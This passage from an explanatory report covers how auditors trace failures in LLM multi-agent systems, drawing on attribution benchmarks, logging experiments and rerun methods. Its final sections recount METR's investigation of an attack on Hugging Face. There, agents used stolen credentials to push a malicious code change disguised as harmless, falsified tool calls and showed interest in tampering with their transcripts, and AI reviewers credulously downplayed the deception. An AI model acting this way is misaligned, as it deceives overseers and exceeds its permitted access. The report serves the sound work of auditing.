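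The step is harder to find than the module for several reasons. A system with five agents may produce a log of 130 steps, so there are many more wrong steps to choose from than wrong agents. On logs of 93 steps or more, every method's step accuracy fell to nearly zero. An early mistake may also have no visible effect until much later. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failure may not appear at the step that caused it. In one of the systems that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, readers found the right step in 52% of cases when it was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third.

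The scoring is also strict, since an answer that is one step off counts as wrong. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues accepted answers within five steps of the correct one, accuracy with the whole log rose from 4.4% to 43.1% on their longer logs. Narrowing a log of 100 steps to 11 would still save an auditor a lot of reading.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find the errors in a trace. Four people with experience in software debugging marked every error in 148 traces in the OpenTelemetry format. They found 841 errors, almost six per trace, and the paper reports high agreement on a separate set of 63 traces. Models had to give both the type and the location of each error, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

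Many of these errors, such as printing more text than the instructions allowed, did little harm. An auditor who finds six errors in a trace still has to work out which, if any, led to the complaint.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The best direct comparison is *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven language models on the 126 shorter runs from Who&When. GPT-5.5 scored highest, identifying the decisive step in 45.2% of them. The highest score on these runs in 2025 was 25.5%.

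This is real progress, but these logs have at most ten steps, and with 126 runs the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The labels have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) report both much better and much worse results. They generated 216 faulty runs of a system with nine kinds of module. Each run was supposed to update one record, but they made one module pass on a valid reference to a different record. Nothing looked wrong until a later module used the reference and updated the wrong record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both traced the fault to the right step 97.2% of the time.

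The same researchers then tested five models on 218 of the naturally occurring failures in TraceElephant. The models found the right step in only 9.6 to 24.3% of cases. This may be partly because Zhu and Pu cut each request to the model down to 3,000 characters, which could have removed the evidence.

| Test | Reader | Right module | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, natural failures | GPT-4o (best method for each column) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
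| Chen, Wang and colleagues, natural failures | GPT-4o, able to look up steps | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, short natural failures | GPT-5.5 | – | 45.2% |
| Zhu and Pu, natural failures, shortened | Five models of 2026 | 16.1–41.7% | 9.6–24.3% |
| Zhu and Pu, planted faults | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.7% | 97.2% |

High scores on planted faults may overstate how well auditors can find real ones. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real runs and found that a simple check for signs of their editing caught every fault in one set. Zhu and Pu compared matched runs to guard against such shortcuts, but their main test covers only one kind of fault. A company's real failures are likely to be messier, so results on natural failures are a better guide for auditors.

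### Does a fuller record help?

A low score can mean that the record lacks the evidence or that the reader missed it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the score alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers have to give the same reader different records of the same runs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues placed a relay between agents and their language models. The relay stored every request and reply, along with any tool calls and results it could capture. The researchers then hid parts of this record from GPT-4o.

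| Record given to the reader | Right module | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter most for finding the step that caused a failure, because they show what information each agent had when it acted. If the office assistant mails the wrong contract, a log of outputs alone can't show whether the right contract was among the search results. Chen, Wang and colleagues also examined the logs in Who&When, which contain mainly outputs, and judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them.

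This is good evidence for keeping a full model log instead of only the model's replies. It doesn't show what logging the other hops would add, because the "everything" in this test was close to a set of complete model logs. Those logs would not have included traffic between a search module and its index, or between a mail module and its server.

Zhu and Pu tested traces that kept every step but little of its content. Given only the general fields that OpenTelemetry defines, the five models still detected nearly every failure. But they found the step where the failure began at most 0.5% of the time, and usually pointed to the later step where the wrong record was updated. A company that leaves prompt and reply recording off could have the same problem.

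They also removed one kind of information at a time. Without the field that showed which reference a module had chosen, no model found the right step in any run. But four of the five models did as well or better without the tools' inputs and results. Zhu and Pu suggest that details of later events can distract a reader from the original fault.

No published study appears to compare attribution from a model log alone with attribution from a trace of every hop. A researcher could run one on a system like the office assistant. The test would need some failures that began in hops the model log covers, such as a badly written search query, and some that began elsewhere, such as an outdated index or a faulty filter. The same readers, both people and models, would get either the model log or the full trace. The researcher would measure module and step accuracy, as well as how often readers named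 a cause that their record couldn't support.

Auditors would almost certainly be better at finding faults in the index or the filter with the full trace than with the model log alone. It is harder to predict whether the full trace would help them find a badly written query, because the model log already contains the query and the extra entries might only distract them. An auditor may therefore do better to start with the model log and open the other records when a specific question arises.

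### When the order of events doesn't settle the cause

Suppose the search module returns another client's contract by mistake, and the language model attaches it to an email. The confidentiality filter should block the email, but a faulty update causes the filter to let it through. Neither fault alone would have disclosed the contract. The trace shows that the search came before the filter, but no entry records that the disclosure required both faults.

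Different rules for attribution give different answers here:

- The rule in Who&When picks the search module, because it is the earliest point at which a correction would have prevented the disclosure.
- The rule in TraceElephant picks the filter, because its job was to catch the mistake.
- *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty modules per failure, each with its own steps, so both would be part of the right answer.

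The list of both faults is the most useful to a company that wants to prevent another disclosure. The older tests accept only one answer, which makes scoring easier, but a reader who names the filter in this example would get no marks under the Who&When rule, even though the filter needs repair.

A different problem arises if each fault is enough by itself to cause the failure. Suppose the model writes a wrong address, and the mail module has an old setting that copies every email to a former supplier. Either fault sends the contract to an outsider, so correcting only one doesn't prevent the disclosure, and a test that changes one step at a time finds no cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everything after the corrected step also goes right, so they count the earlier fault as the cause.

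The auditor could test combinations of corrections instead. But with n suspected steps there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten suspects give 1,024.

Sometimes the record fits two different causes equally well. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs in which the fault began in different modules but the visible records were identical. They told the models to report when the evidence was insufficient, which was the correct answer for these pairs. When the records contained a lot of other detail, Claude Opus 5 still named a cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case.

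Telling the models to rule out other explanations before answering reduced the figures for the first three to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but made no difference to the other two. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrongly reported insufficient evidence in 34% of answerable cases, up from 24.3%. An auditor who uses a model to read records should therefore test it on some where the cause can't be known.

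### Running it again with one step changed

An auditor who suspects a step can rerun the system with that step corrected. The software replays the recorded results up to that step, substitutes the corrected version, and lets the system continue. If the assistant mailed an old contract, for example, the auditor could add the newer one to the search results and see which file the model picks.

One rerun proves little, because a language model may respond differently each time. Suppose the model would pick the old contract in 60% of runs with the original search results. Then a rerun has a 40% chance of success even if the correction makes no difference. What the auditor needs to estimate is

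effect = P(failure with the original step) − P(failure with the corrected step)

and this takes repeated runs of both versions. If the assistant picks the old contract in six of ten runs with the original results and in none of ten with the corrected ones, the search results very probably mattered. If the correction had no effect, all six failures would fall in the original group only about once in 185 times.

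Seyedghorban and colleagues used the same idea in reverse by adding a delay to a working system and measuring the effect. They ran each of 30 tasks five times with the delay and five times without it, but in ChatDev the effect on running time still varied widely.

Chen, Wang and colleagues used reruns to choose among up to three suspected steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220, and barely changed module accuracy. They watched only the next three steps after each change, because random differences build up over longer runs. The test therefore shows whether the agent behaves better over those steps, not whether the whole task would have succeeded. They also made the correction by adding guidance to the agent's input, which might help at many steps that didn't cause the failure.

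Outside data, such as the search index, may also have changed since the original run. The rerun can use recorded results until the corrected step leads the model to make a call that wasn't in the original run. The company then needs a copy of the index from the date of that run. It also needs a dummy mail server so that the rerun doesn't send real emails.

The original model may be unavailable too, as it was for METR after OpenAI withdrew the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Auditors who use another model for the rerun can show that the search results were misleading, but not that they misled the original model.

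### AI readers that believed what they read

METR's investigation of that attack shows how AI readers perform on a real case. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to finish a two-million-token transcript. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

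Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the main problem with this analysis was that "it was very credulous", according to The Indian Express. The readers were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were studying. They were also confused by code words such as "poisoned", which the attacking agents used for an agent that had seen the answer to its task and expected to be disqualified.

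METR gives an example of AI readers' credulity. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change as something harmless. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case. It replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious, and gave as one reason that other agents on the message board had approved it.

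Other mistakes were simpler. One reader left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. A search for falsified tool calls missed some by the agent that had started the message board. Results also depended heavily on how a question was worded. In one search, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but looser criteria raised the figure to about 50%.

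The investigators checked the work by reading samples of the original transcripts, rewriting their instructions to the AI readers, and having further AI agents review some findings. They also compared results with other evidence. For example, they traced sampled messages back to their authors and tested estimated times against exact ones. These comparisons are the most convincing checks because they don't depend on an AI reader's judgement of what an agent meant. The transcript samples were harder to check because a short extract often made no sense without many pages of context.

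METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. It also couldn't rule out that its readers had been deliberately misleading, though it saw no specific case. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. An auditor can reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer for the second reading, and by having a person read the original entries behind any finding that assigns blame.
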